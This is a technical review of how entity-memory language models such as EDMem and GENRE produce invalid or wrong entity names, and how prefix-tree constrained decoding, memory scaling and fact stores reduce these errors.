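| Explain why it is false that the Chicago Symphony Orchestra started in Indiana | It started in Utah | Utah | Illinois; Chicago; Cook County, Illinois; Wisconsin; United States |
| Where is Niagara? | It is in Niagara County, Pennsylvania, United States | Niagara County, Pennsylvania | Niagara County in New York; Niagara's regional municipality; the city of Niagara Falls, New York; the falls themselves; Wayne County in New York |
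| What is your favourite cheerleading move? | The hula hoop, "a dance performed by hula hoops" | hula hoop | Haka; Human pyramid; Jumping; Push-up; Tumbling (gymnastics) |
| The history of Canada | Canada was a colony of "English and French" | English | Great Britain; United Kingdom; England; British Empire; British people |

**The model spells an invalid name.** "Niagara County, Pennsylvania" is a real case of the "Ann Leigh" problem. The entry with the most weight was Niagara County, New York, and the model copied the county correctly but got the state wrong. The county and the state both exist, but the memory has no entry for the combination. A simple check against the list of names would catch this error.

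**The model writes a valid name that it didn't read.** "Utah" would pass the same comparison because it is a valid name, though it was outside the five highest-weighted entries. It may have been among the other 95 in the blend. There is reason to think the error arose when the model spelled out the name, not during the lookup. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the output to the names of the top five entries, the lookup returned the same five in a slightly different order, and the model wrote "Illinois". The hula hoop seems to be a similar case, though a reader might not notice, since the memory's suggestions included the push-up and the haka, a Māori dance.

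If the decoder writes a name without a start marker, it doesn't look that name up in the memory. The memory can still have some influence if the encoder looked up entities in the question. EDMem uses markers inconsistently. In its free-form answer about Canada, it marked "country" as an entity, but in its restricted mode it wrote the word as ordinary text.

The training data partly explains why the model can write names its memory doesn't supply. Wikipedia's editors usually link only the first mention of an entity on a page, so most later mentions have no link. Zhang and colleagues used a table of aliases to label many of these, which raised the number of labeled mentions from 249 million to 468 million. In the 50 passages they checked, 92% of the added labels were correct. That figure doesn't count mentions that remained unlabeled, each of which trains the model to write a name without using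 its memory.

**The model retrieves the wrong entries.** A lookup can also fail before the decoder writes anything. When Zhang and colleagues hid mentions in Wikipedia passages, EDMem's first choice was the right entity for 71.4% of them. As in the example of Marrick and Dunholt, the model may then use the wrong entry and give a false answer, or write the right name from its weights instead. A better lookup would prevent the false answer, but a user wouldn't notice the failed lookup when the answer is correct.

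The Canada example is harder to classify. All five entries fit the context, and "English" could well be an alias of one of them, England. The lookup may have worked, and the token head may then have produced the adjective where the sentence needed the name of a country. If so, the sentence is wrong even though the entry is right and the name is valid.

### How often models write invalid names

Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often EDMem writes an invalid name, though they could have done so easily, since the markers show where each name begins and ends and the alias table lists the valid ones. Their closest measure for longer texts is entity coverage, the share of entities in a human-written reference that also appear in the model's output, so an answer could mention every entity in the reference, add an invented one and still score 100%.

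Zhang and colleagues' question-answering results are only indirect evidence of how often EDMem generates invalid names. They also trained EncMem, which has the same kind of memory but no decoder, so it can only answer with a stored entity. On questions whose answer is an entity, EncMem did slightly better than free-form EDMem on TriviaQA (48.6% against 48.3%) and clearly better on WebQuestions (43.8% against 40.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute EDMem's similar shortfall against EaE to free-form generation, which can produce an answer of any form. But the scores don't separate invalid names from valid but wrong ones, so we can't use them to calculate how often EDMem generates invalid names.

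In *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025) measured the hallucination rate for a related task, in which their models translated questions into SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge bases. The queries refer to entities by their identifiers in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, where Albert Einstein is Q937. They counted a query as hallucinated if it contained at least one identifier that was not in their store.

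They compared three ways of producing the identifiers, using three models from 2024 or earlier (T5-Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o) and three sets of test questions. When the models wrote the queries directly, an average of 75.4% of the queries contained an invalid identifier. When a search program first added likely identifiers to the prompt, the average fell to 8.7%. Even with valid identifiers in the prompt, the models sometimes wrote others, just as EDMem can read an entry and write something else.

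In the third method, the model wrote a name and a short description instead of each identifier, and a program replaced each pair with the closest match in the store. This cut the rate to 0.01% in one test and to zero in the other eight.

These rates probably don't carry over to EDMem. An identifier such as Q937 is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from a name's sound or meaning, and one wrong digit makes it incorrect. The store also held only identifiers that appear in the dataset, so some of the "hallucinated" ones may exist in Wikidata. Still, the results show that validity can improve while accuracy falls. Compared with adding identifiers to the prompt, the third method cut GPT-4o's rate of invalid identifiers on QALD-10, the hardest set of questions, from 11.4% to zero. The program always found a stored identifier, but often the wrong one, and the share of queries with exactly the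 right entities fell from 74.6% to 65.5%.

### Answers that don't need the memory

If the table were EDMem's only source of names, the model could not answer with the table empty. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding a random share of the table's million entities, retraining the model, and measuring its accuracy on TriviaQA. They repeated this for several shares, up to the whole table.

EncMem's accuracy fell almost to zero with no entities available, because it could only pick at random. Free-form EDMem's accuracy fell from 42.2% to about 27.5%, the score of an otherwise similar encoder-decoder with no memory. Nearly all of the drop was on questions whose answer is an entity. Accuracy on other answers, such as numbers, hardly changed with the size of the memory.

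So EDMem has a second source of answers, the ordinary weights of its encoder and decoder. A version trained without any memory reaches about two-thirds of the full model's score. That result measures how well the weights can learn to answer alone, so it can't establish how many of the full model's correct answers bypass its memory. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model each time, and the version without memory may have learned to store in its weights what the full version might have left in the memory table.

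Cheng and colleagues switched off their model's Engram memory without retraining. This approach has the opposite weakness, because it probably understates what the weights can do. Even so, the model kept between 29% and 44% of its scores across tests of factual knowledge. The memories and models in the two experiments are too different to compare the results directly, but in both, the models kept a substantial share of their answers without the memory.

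Ordinary layers can identify an entity without a memory table. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier research in which researchers gave a language model the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and translated the hidden state at "Wales" into text after each layer. In the first three layers, the hidden state represented Wales, the country. By the fourth it represented a title held by women, by the fifth the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and by the sixth Diana herself. EDMem reads its memory after the fourth layer, when its hidden state may already partly identify the entity, and eight more layers can refine that identification. Those layers can use the memory's vector, combine it with what they compute, or give it little weight.

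### The case for free-form output

Because free-form output doesn't depend on the table, it can give answers the table doesn't contain. Some answers in the usual question sets are dates, numbers or phrases instead of entities. EaE and EncMem can answer only with entities, so they get all of these wrong. Free-form EDMem got 9.6% of them right on TriviaQA and 16.2% on Natural Questions, slightly more than BART, an ordinary encoder-decoder of similar design (9.3% and 16.0%). On Natural Questions, even this low score was enough to put free-form EDMem ahead of EncMem overall, by 29.1% to 25.5%, although EncMem did better on entities.

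Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question asking how fast, in miles per hour, the ground moves at the equator as the Earth rotates. EncMem answered "Speed", the closest entry in its table. Free-form EDMem answered "18,000 mph", which matches the answer in TriviaQA, but that answer is wrong. The Earth's circumference is about 24,900 miles, and it turns once a day, so the true speed is a little over 1,000 miles per hour. A model would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so EDMem may have picked up the figure from a similar question in its training data. The example shows that free-form generation can produce a number, but not that the number came from a reliable source.

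Free-form output also allows whole sentences, which EaE can't produce. Zhang and colleagues tested EDMem on four tasks that call for them: answering web search questions in full sentences (MS MARCO), explaining why a claim is true or false (CREAK), answering open-ended questions from Reddit (ELI5), and holding a conversation about a topic (Wizard of Wikipedia). They measured how many of the entities in the reference text appeared in the output, excluding any that the model could have copied from the input.

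| Task | BART | Free-form EDMem |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| CREAK | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| ELI5 | 14.8% | 18.6% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 4.1% | 6.8% |

The memory evidently helps even when the model isn't forced to use it. Human ratings also showed the difference. For two of the tasks, MS MARCO and CREAK, three annotators rated 50 answers from each model from 1 to 3 on how closely they matched the meaning of the reference. Free-form EDMem averaged 2.38 on MS MARCO, compared with 1.57 for BART. On CREAK the averages were 2.05 and 1.63. The samples are small, and the annotators compared the answers with a reference instead of checking each name, so a fluent answer with one false detail might still have scored well.

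On CREAK, the memory made a difference only when the reference mentioned at least one entity. In those cases, EDMem's answers overlapped more with the reference than BART's did. A system that writes explanations has to get names right and also write ordinary text, and a strict list of allowed outputs would rule out most of the words it needs. Restricting only the names and leaving the rest of the sentence free is a more promising approach.

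### Turning up the memory's influence

If a lookup changes the hidden state too little to affect the model's output, a natural remedy is to strengthen its effect. *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination* (Kollias, Das and Chaudhury, 2024) tries this with Larimar, a model with a memory that users can write to while it runs. Larimar has an encoder that turns text into a vector, a memory that stores these vectors together in a 512 × 768 matrix, and a decoder based on GPT-2. For each query, the memory returns a single vector, called a readout, that conditions everything the decoder writes.

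The test used 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written, many with serious errors, and the Wikipedia articles on the same people. For each biography, Kollias and colleagues:

1. paired each of GPT-3's sentences with the following sentence from the real article;
2. wrote the pair to Larimar's memory;
3. queried the memory with GPT-3's sentence alone, and had the decoder continue from it;
4. joined the outputs into a new biography and compared it with the real one.

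The memory therefore already held the correct text, and ROUGE-L measured how much of it the decoder reproduced. ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts, in both words and word order, from 0 to 1.

At first Larimar scored only 0.39, below the 0.49 of GRACE, a method that corrects a model by adding an editable layer of stored corrections. Kollias and colleagues then compared the vectors going into the memory with those coming out. The directions were almost identical, within a small fraction of a degree, but the vectors coming out were three to four times shorter. So they multiplied every readout by a fixed number, s, without any further training:

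| s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The best result was close to the 0.79 that Larimar reached when the researchers skipped the lookup and gave the decoder the original vector. The method behind that result took about 3 seconds per biography, compared with at least 38 for GRACE.

This is a large improvement, but weaker evidence about hallucination than the paper's title suggests. ROUGE-L measures overlap with Wikipedia, not whether each statement is true. The paper's sample biography is of John Russell Reynolds, a neurologist whom GPT-3 had described as a lawyer. With s = 4, Larimar recovered his birthplace, his grandfather's name and his medical degree. But it also wrote that he studied "his father's profession in Parliament" and became a Queen's Counsel, a senior barrister, in 1859. The second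 error came from GPT-3's text, which was part of the query. Kollias and colleagues also found the best value of s on the same 238 biographies they used to report the result, so that value might work less well elsewhere.

The method corrects readouts that point in the right direction but are too short, as Larimar's were, and other memories may not have that fault. In EDMem, a lookup can return a blend of the wrong rows, and strengthening it would make the error worse. EDMem also rescales the sum of the hidden state h and the memory vector m. If the memory vector were s times longer, the result would be LayerNorm(h + s m), which approaches LayerNorm(m) as s grows. The marker's hidden state, which carries the context of the sentence, would contribute less and less. And since softmax never gives a token zero probability, even a much stronger lookup couldn't rule out "Ann Leigh".

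*Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) builds on Larimar but describes Larimar's reading and writing mechanisms as insufficient for questions that require connecting several facts. A longer readout wouldn't obviously help with such questions, because the difficulty is finding the second fact.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues tried amplification on more recent models in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). Their systems store facts from past conversations as text and put the relevant ones in the prompt, so there is no memory vector to scale. Instead, they identified the internal features that the models use to extract and read facts, and multiplied their activity by 2 to 10 in four sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family. In the 8-billion-parameter version, recall of facts rose from 90.0% to between 91.8% and 93.2%, depending on the multiplier.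 In the 4-billion-parameter version, multiplying by 5 cut recall from 83.8% to 21.8%, while multiplying by 10 raised it to 86.6%. The 14-billion-parameter version showed no consistent pattern, and no multiplier worked reliably across sizes. Amplifying random features changed the results by less than one point, so the effects were specific to the features they had identified.

A model sometimes does better when it relies less on its memory. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an Engram-style memory to two Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry problems. Keeping the memory always on corrected some answers but made others wrong. On questions about laboratory protocols, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 60% without the memory and 39% with it. Bi and colleagues then built a router, a set of rules that use features of each question to set whether the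 memory is used, in which layers, and how strongly. With the router, which can weaken the memory's contribution but not amplify it, the model scored 61%.

In the three tasks for which Bi and colleagues show the comparison, the router beat random switching that used the memory equally often, so the choice of questions mattered, not just how often the memory was on. But they tuned the router's rules separately for each task and model, so it isn't a general method. The tasks also involve procedures and molecules, where a wrong association can cause errors in later reasoning steps, and the best settings for recalling a person's name could be different.

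## Restricting the output to valid names with prefix trees

Constrained decoding rules out invalid names, whereas strengthening a memory can only make them less likely. At each step, a program outside the model blocks every token that couldn't lead to an allowed name, and the model chooses among the rest.

### Spelling names along a tree

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao et al., 2020) applied this idea to entities with a model called GENRE, which reads a passage with one mention marked and writes the title of the matching Wikipedia article. GENRE is an ordinary encoder-decoder based on BART, with no table of entity vectors. Its weights store the information it learned about entities, and its only external store is a list of about six million titles.

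The program arranges the list as a prefix tree. Suppose the list contains only Ann Lee and Anna Leigh, the two people from the earlier example, and that each word is one token. The root has two branches, "Ann", which leads only to "Lee", and "Anna", which leads only to "Leigh". As the model writes, the program follows the same tokens down the tree. At each step, it masks every token that has no branch there, which means it sets the probability of writing that token next to zero. Once the model has written "Ann", it can no longer write "Leigh".

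Some titles begin with another title, as "Paris Hilton" begins with "Paris". The tree therefore also records where a title may end. After "Paris", the model can stop or continue along a branch.

GENRE could in principle compute the probability of all six million titles and pick the highest, but that would take far too long. It uses beam search instead, which keeps a small number of partial names (ten, for instance) and works as follows:

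1. Extend each partial name with every token the tree allows.
2. Multiply the probability of the partial name by that of the new token.
3. Keep the ten most probable results and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the names are complete, then return the most probable one.

The search time depends on the number of partial names and the length of the titles, which average six tokens, but not on the number of titles. The prefix tree is also small, with about 17 million internal nodes that take up 600 megabytes, whereas storing a vector of 1,024 numbers for every Wikipedia page would need about 24 gigabytes.

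De Cao and colleagues measured the effect of the constraint using six sets of passages. They reported average F1 scores, which combine the precision and recall of the model's links.

| Allowed output | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A short list of candidate titles for each mention | 88.8 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 |
| Any string | 79.6 |

Restricting the output to real titles added 5.5 points on average, with gains of 4.8 to 6.9 across the six sets. Without the restriction, the model often wrote something close to a title but not identical to it, or wrote a different title. The short lists added another 3.7 points on average, but their effect varied much more, from 1.0 to 7.4. This gain depended on earlier research that had already narrowed down the candidates for the same passages.

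The model must still predict the correct title. On another test, De Cao and colleagues trained a version of GENRE to write a number for each entity instead of its title, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 68.5%. Numbers are as easy to check against a list as titles, but these numbers are arbitrary, like Wikidata's identifiers.

Adding an entity is easy because the list holds only names. De Cao and colleagues collected 50 mentions of entities whose Wikipedia articles dated from 2020, after the model's training data ended, and added the article titles to the list. GENRE identified all 19 entities whose title matched the mention exactly, and 14 of the other 31. EaE would have needed a newly trained row for each entity. The exact matches only required GENRE to copy the mention, and adding a title gives the model no other information about the entity.

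### How masking can reverse a ranking

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer sum to one. Many systems rescale them at each step so that they do. This can change which name ranks first.

In the earlier example, the model gave "Ann" a probability of 0.6 and "Anna" 0.4, and after "Ann" it gave "Lee" 0.45. To make the effect easier to see, raise the probability of "Leigh" after "Anna" from 0.7 to 0.9. The two valid names then compare like this:

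| Name | Model's own probability | Masked and rescaled at each step | Share of the probability of valid names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Lee | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.27 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.43 |
| Anna Leigh | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.36 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.57 |

The model gives Anna Leigh a higher probability than Ann Lee, but rescaling at each step reverses their order. Both first tokens are allowed, so the first step changes nothing. At the second step, each branch allows only one token, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. The low probability the model gave "Lee" after "Ann" therefore no longer reduces Ann Lee's score.

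Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If α_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, the rescaled probability of a valid string is:

q(string) = P(string) ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For Ann Lee this is 0.27 ÷ (1 × 0.45) = 0.6, and for Anna Leigh it is 0.36 ÷ (1 × 0.9) = 0.4. Rescaling raises a name's probability more when the model assigned less probability to valid continuations.

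GENRE avoids the problem by not rescaling. It calculates the probabilities first, then masks the forbidden tokens and leaves the others unchanged, so beam search compares 0.27 with 0.36. De Cao and colleagues tried both methods, and this one worked better. They don't explain why, but reversals like this are a likely reason. Beam search must also keep enough partial names. If it kept only one, it would drop "Anna" at the first step and return Ann Lee with or without rescaling.

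A system that picks tokens at random, as chatbots often do, must rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The distortion can be large. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that considers all 32 strings of five binary digits equally likely, under a rule that permits 17 of them. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17. Only one of them, 00000, starts with 0, so masking gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 a probability of 1/32.

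*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact method would weight each allowed token by the probability that the model would then complete a valid output. In the example, "Ann" would count for 0.6 × 0.45 and "Anna" for 0.4 × 0.9. This is easy to calculate for two names, and a system choosing among five or ten could compute the full probability of each. With millions of names or a complex grammar, the system has to estimate these weights.

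Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that, as far as they know, the standard tools, including those behind commercial services such as OpenAI's, mask one step at a time. Their method generates several outputs in parallel and periodically drops or duplicates some to correct the bias. A small statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, estimates which tokens are likely to lead to a valid ending. In tests on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords, their method needed far fewer parallel outputs than correcting the bias of ordinary masking did.

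### Restricting names in EDMem

Zhang and colleagues borrowed GENRE's prefix trees for EDMem, but built each tree from only the few entities that the memory ranks highest. The memory can then affect a name both by changing the hidden states, as in free-form generation, and by determining which names the decoder can write.

In **static entity linking**, EDMem shortlists entities before it starts to answer. It reads the question followed by a start marker, and its entity head picks the most likely answers, whose names form a prefix tree. If the decoder then writes a start marker, it must follow the tree until the name ends. Otherwise, it can answer freely, for example with a number.

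In **dynamic entity linking**, EDMem makes a new shortlist at every start marker, using the text it has written so far. This is how it wrote "Illinois" instead of "Utah" in the orchestra example. Dynamic linking suits whole sentences, where each name may need a different shortlist.

Zhang and colleagues compared the modes on three question sets. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

| Question set | Type of answer | Free-form | Static | Dynamic |
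|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | All | 42.2 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| | Entities | 48.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| | Other | 9.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Natural Questions | All | 29.1 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| | Entities | 34.3 | 37.4 | 33.4 |
| | Other | 16.2 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| WebQuestions | All | 36.5 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| | Entities | 40.2 | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| | Other | 7.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Static linking did best overall on all three sets. It gained 3 to 6 points on entity answers and lost 3 to 5 on other answers. Most answers are entities, so the gains outweighed the losses. At the rates in the table, static linking would beat free-form generation on questions like TriviaQA's if at least 46% of the answers were entities.

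The losses come from mistaken start markers, which do more damage in the restricted modes. With a prefix tree, a start marker commits the decoder to one of the names on the list, so it can write a number only if it doesn't write a marker first. In free-form generation, it can write a number even after a marker.

Removing invalid names does not explain the whole gain on entities. EncMem never produces an invalid name, yet it did barely better than free-form generation on TriviaQA's entity questions. In static linking, the entity head shortlists candidates and the token head chooses among them, so each answer depends on both heads. The prefix tree also makes the decoder use the table's spelling of a name, which helps under exact-match scoring.

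Dynamic linking did worse than free-form generation on Natural Questions, even when the answer was an entity. Zhang and colleagues don't say why. One possible reason is that the right entity was sometimes missing from the shortlist. A restricted decoder can't output a missing name, but a free-form decoder can still generate it from its weights. Static linking may be less affected because it has a separate step trained to pick the answer entity based on the question.

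The restrictions take some extra time. On about 11,000 TriviaQA questions, using eight GPUs, free-form generation took 28 seconds, dynamic linking 48 and static linking 59.

Longer texts have no single answer entity, so static linking doesn't work for them, and Zhang and colleagues compared only the other two modes. The table uses the same measures of coverage and correctness as the earlier comparison with BART, and gives ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100.

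| Task | Coverage, free-form | Coverage, dynamic | ROUGE-L, free-form | ROUGE-L, dynamic | Correctness, free-form | Correctness, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 25.3 | 28.5 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 2.38 | 2.49 |
| CREAK | 16.7 | 18.8 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 2.05 | 2.04 |
| ELI5 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 24.0 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 6.8 | 7.8 | 16.5 | 17.0 | Not rated | Not rated |

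Dynamic linking produced more of the expected entities on every task, but its effect on overall text quality was small and mixed. Correctness rose slightly on MS MARCO and stayed the same on CREAK, where an explanation of a claim can contain only real names and still get the relation between them wrong. On ELI5 and Wizard of Wikipedia, annotators ranked the answers for informativeness and reasonableness instead of rating their correctness, and on average they placed dynamic linking above free-form generation on both. The samples are again small, and Zhang and colleagues tested for significance only against BART.

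Dynamic linking also restricts only the text between markers, so a name that the decoder writes without them can still be invalid.

### From valid names to valid facts

A prefix tree of names prevents the model from generating "Ann Leigh" but contains no facts about either woman. A tree can also store complete facts, and restricting the output to those facts then gives the model information.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) uses a prefix tree built from 800 million Wikidata facts. The prompt instructs an ordinary chatbot to write "Fact:" whenever it needs a fact. This command switches on the constraint, the model writes one stored fact, and it then returns to free text. For example, when the model looks up the film director Danny Boyle, it would otherwise continue with "born", but no stored fact about him begins that way, so the constraint steers it to "date of birth". It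 would then start the year wrongly, but the tree allows only the stored date, 20 October 1956. The stored fact therefore determines the date, which a list of valid dates could not do.

The tree takes up 95 gigabytes on disk. In a test with a small model, the constraint made generation only 1.3% slower. Pozzi and colleagues then compared chatbots with and without the constraint, using the same prompt. Without it, the model still wrote "facts", but from memory. These are the results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which also judged the answers. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of the answers given that were correct.

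| Question set | Precision, free | Precision, constrained | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.4% | 93.6% | 56.5% | 81.0% |
| Mintaka | 83.7% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| WebQSP | 82.1% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| Private bank data | 23.1% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 42.8% |

Precision rose on every set, but accuracy fell on Mintaka and WebQSP. The model could already answer most of the questions in those two sets, and the prompt required it to answer "I don't know" if it found no supporting fact. Each public set was a sample of 200 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

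The models had probably never been trained on the bank data, so it is the clearest test of whether valid facts lead to correct answers. Every fact the constrained model wrote was in the store, but only half of its answers were right. It did worst on counting questions, with less than 10% correct, because it had to find every relevant fact and determine when it had found them all. The tree can also be searched only from left to right, so the model must generate the beginning of a fact correctly to reach the rest.

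Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, restrict the model to chains of facts. Their system, GCR, uses a knowledge graph, which is a knowledge base viewed as a network in which entities are points and relations are the links between them. To answer a question, it:

1. identifies the entities in the question and finds every path of one or two links that starts from them;
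2. turns the paths into text and builds a prefix tree from them;
3. has a small model, fine-tuned for the task, write a path from the tree and then an answer;
4. repeats this for ten paths at once, using beam search;
5. gives all the paths and answers to a general chatbot, which writes the final answer.

The probability of a path w and an answer a to a question x is:

P(a, w | x) = P(a | x, w) × Π P(w_i | x, w₁, …, w_i₋₁) × C(w_i | w₁, …, w_i₋₁)

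The factor C is 1 if the token continues a path in the tree and 0 otherwise. It applies to every token of the path, but not to the answer's probability, P(a | x, w).

Luo and colleagues claim "zero reasoning hallucination" for GCR, by which they mean that every path the model writes exists in the graph. They tested this by measuring how often a correct answer came with a real path, with and without the constraint. With the constraint, the figure was 100% on both question sets, WebQSP and CWQ (Complex WebQuestions), which was guaranteed because the tree contains only real paths.

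Without the constraint, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ had a real path, but the share of questions the system answered correctly hardly changed, so the invented paths evidently made little difference to the answers. In one example, the model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he was from "Mobile, Alabama". On WebQSP, accuracy fell noticeably without the constraint, so real paths helped there.

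The constraint doesn't stop the small model from writing a true path and then ignoring it, as it ignored the false one about Tampa. The general chatbot can also ignore all ten paths. A real path also doesn't always prove the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path shows only that they have a child together, not that they are married.

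When Luo and colleagues scored the small model's answers directly, without the general chatbot, precision was 58.0% on WebQSP and 32.8% on CWQ, even though every path was real. The general chatbot raised precision to 80.0% and 61.1% by sorting through the answers. "Zero hallucination" therefore means only that the graph supports every path, and does not measure how often the answers are false.

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method and got similar results. It had models alternate between stored triples and free text, with each triple connected to an entity already mentioned. Without the constraint, 11% to 20% of the triples were not in the graph or didn't connect. The constraint eliminated these invalid triples and raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA by two to three points. But measured against the triples the questions required, the F1 score was only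 between 69 and 80, and many of the remaining steps were true but irrelevant to the question.

### When the right answer is on the list

If the correct answer is on the allowed list, masking cannot lower its probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Constrained Decoding* for a model that samples its answer at random, given the same prompt and reasoning with and without masking. They use Reddy and colleagues' formula, in which the constrained probability of the correct answer is its original probability divided by a product of αs, none of which is greater than 1.

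They also tested the effect on open models from four families, including Qwen3.5, with up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. With the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free decoding, and ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. These tasks are much simpler than choosing an entity, but the results show that constraints are still useful for recent models.

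However, raising the right name's probability doesn't guarantee that it ranks first. Suppose that Anna Leigh is the right answer in the example. Masking and rescaling raise her probability from 0.36 to 0.4, consistent with the proof. Before masking, hers was the most probable of the four possible names, ahead of Ann Leigh (0.33), Ann Lee (0.27) and Anna Lee (0.04). After rescaling, she comes second to Ann Lee. A system that samples would be right slightly more often, but one that returns the most probable name would now be wrong.

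The proof also fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer. EDMem can exclude it whenever it makes a shortlist, and GCR can when it searches only two links from the entities in the question, because some CWQ questions need up to four. A shortlist makes the remaining names more likely whether or not the correct one is among them. If EDMem's shortlist for the orchestra had contained Utah but not Illinois, EDMem could not have produced the correct answer. A longer list reduces this risk but allows more wrong names, and a list of all Wikipedia titles would again allow "Utah".

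Constraints can also interfere with the model's reasoning if they apply too early. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and allowed it to write only a field containing the answer. It wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. When it wrote an unconstrained draft before filling in the field, it gave the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, drafting first raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 15.2% to 39.0%.

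Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to less distortion, since a model that has already written the answer is more likely to continue in the required format. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses to differences in prompts and output formats, and find that the losses disappear when prompts and formats are held constant. The draft also lets the model work through the problem, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. Either way, it makes sense to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final name.

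### Limits that remain with a perfect model

Some errors would remain even if a model had perfect knowledge. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that find documents by writing their identifiers token by token, much as GENRE writes titles. The paper imagines a model that predicts exactly how relevant every possible document is to a query, then restricts it to a real collection containing only some of those documents.

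The model's first token can already be wrong, because its probability includes the probability of documents that aren't in the collection. Similarly, in the Ann Lee example, the probability of 0.6 for "Ann" includes 0.33 for Ann Leigh, who doesn't exist. The mask can't account for this at the first step because it only checks that at least one valid name begins with "Ann".

Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For a large vocabulary and a randomly chosen collection, they show that it is at least about:

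0.05 × A ÷ p

Here p is the share of all possible documents that the collection contains, and A measures how concentrated relevance is on a few documents. The error is therefore larger for small collections and for queries with few good matches. A question with one correct answer is an extreme case of such a query, though the proof no longer holds when A is close to 1.

Beam search can also drop the best document, because it scores a partial identifier by the combined probability of everything that could follow. A branch with many mediocre documents can therefore displace a branch with one excellent document. Wu and colleagues prove that, when relevant documents are rare, the top-scoring branch very likely contains one, but the leading branches may include only about half of the branches that contain relevant documents.

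Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this weakness in a collection of 8.8 million web passages, using relevance scores from an existing search model. For the largest set of queries, the top branch at the first step contained a highly relevant passage 90.5% of the time, but the top 50 branches included only 67.5% of the branches with such passages. The weakness matters more when a question asks for a list, or when a system needs a reliable shortlist, than when a question has one answer. They caution that their results depend on assumptions that may not hold in real systems.

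### Keeping the list current

A constraint is only as up to date as its list. This matters for YouTube, where a language model recommends videos by writing their identifiers (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026, *Vectorizing the Trie*). Without a constraint, such a model can write identifiers that don't exist or that belong to old videos. In one use, Google restricts the model to 20 million recent videos.

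Speed was the main obstacle. An ordinary prefix tree, run on the computer's main processor, doubled the time the model took. Su and colleagues converted the tree into a table that the AI chips can read directly, which cut the added time to 0.033 milliseconds per token, or 0.25% of the total. *FlashTrie* (2026) reports that a system for selecting search advertisements can search lists of billions of items, far longer than a list of every Wikipedia title, in under 3 milliseconds.

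Su and colleagues build the table in advance, so the operators have to rebuild it when the list changes. Until they do, the model can't recommend a newly uploaded video and can still recommend one that should have been removed. A store of facts has the same limitation. If Danny Boyle's date of birth were wrong in Wikidata, ReFactX would stop the model from writing the correct date as a fact, even if the model would otherwise have produced it.

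## What happens when the memory has no entry for the answer

Every entity memory lacks some answers, and even EaE's million-row table had no match for 15% of those in TriviaQA. When the answer is missing, a system can return the nearest entry it has, answer from its weights, or decline to answer.

Suppose someone again asks which town the composer Ada Lorne comes from. The answer is Marrick, but this time the memory has no entry for Marrick, only for Dunholt and other towns.

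| Design | Reply | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Return the nearest stored entity | "Dunholt" | A valid name that is false |
| Fall back on parametric knowledge | "Marrick" if the weights hold the fact, otherwise a guess such as "Marwick" | A plausible name with no entry behind it |
| Decline | "I can't find that" | A needless refusal, if the weights hold the fact or the lookup has missed an entry that exists |

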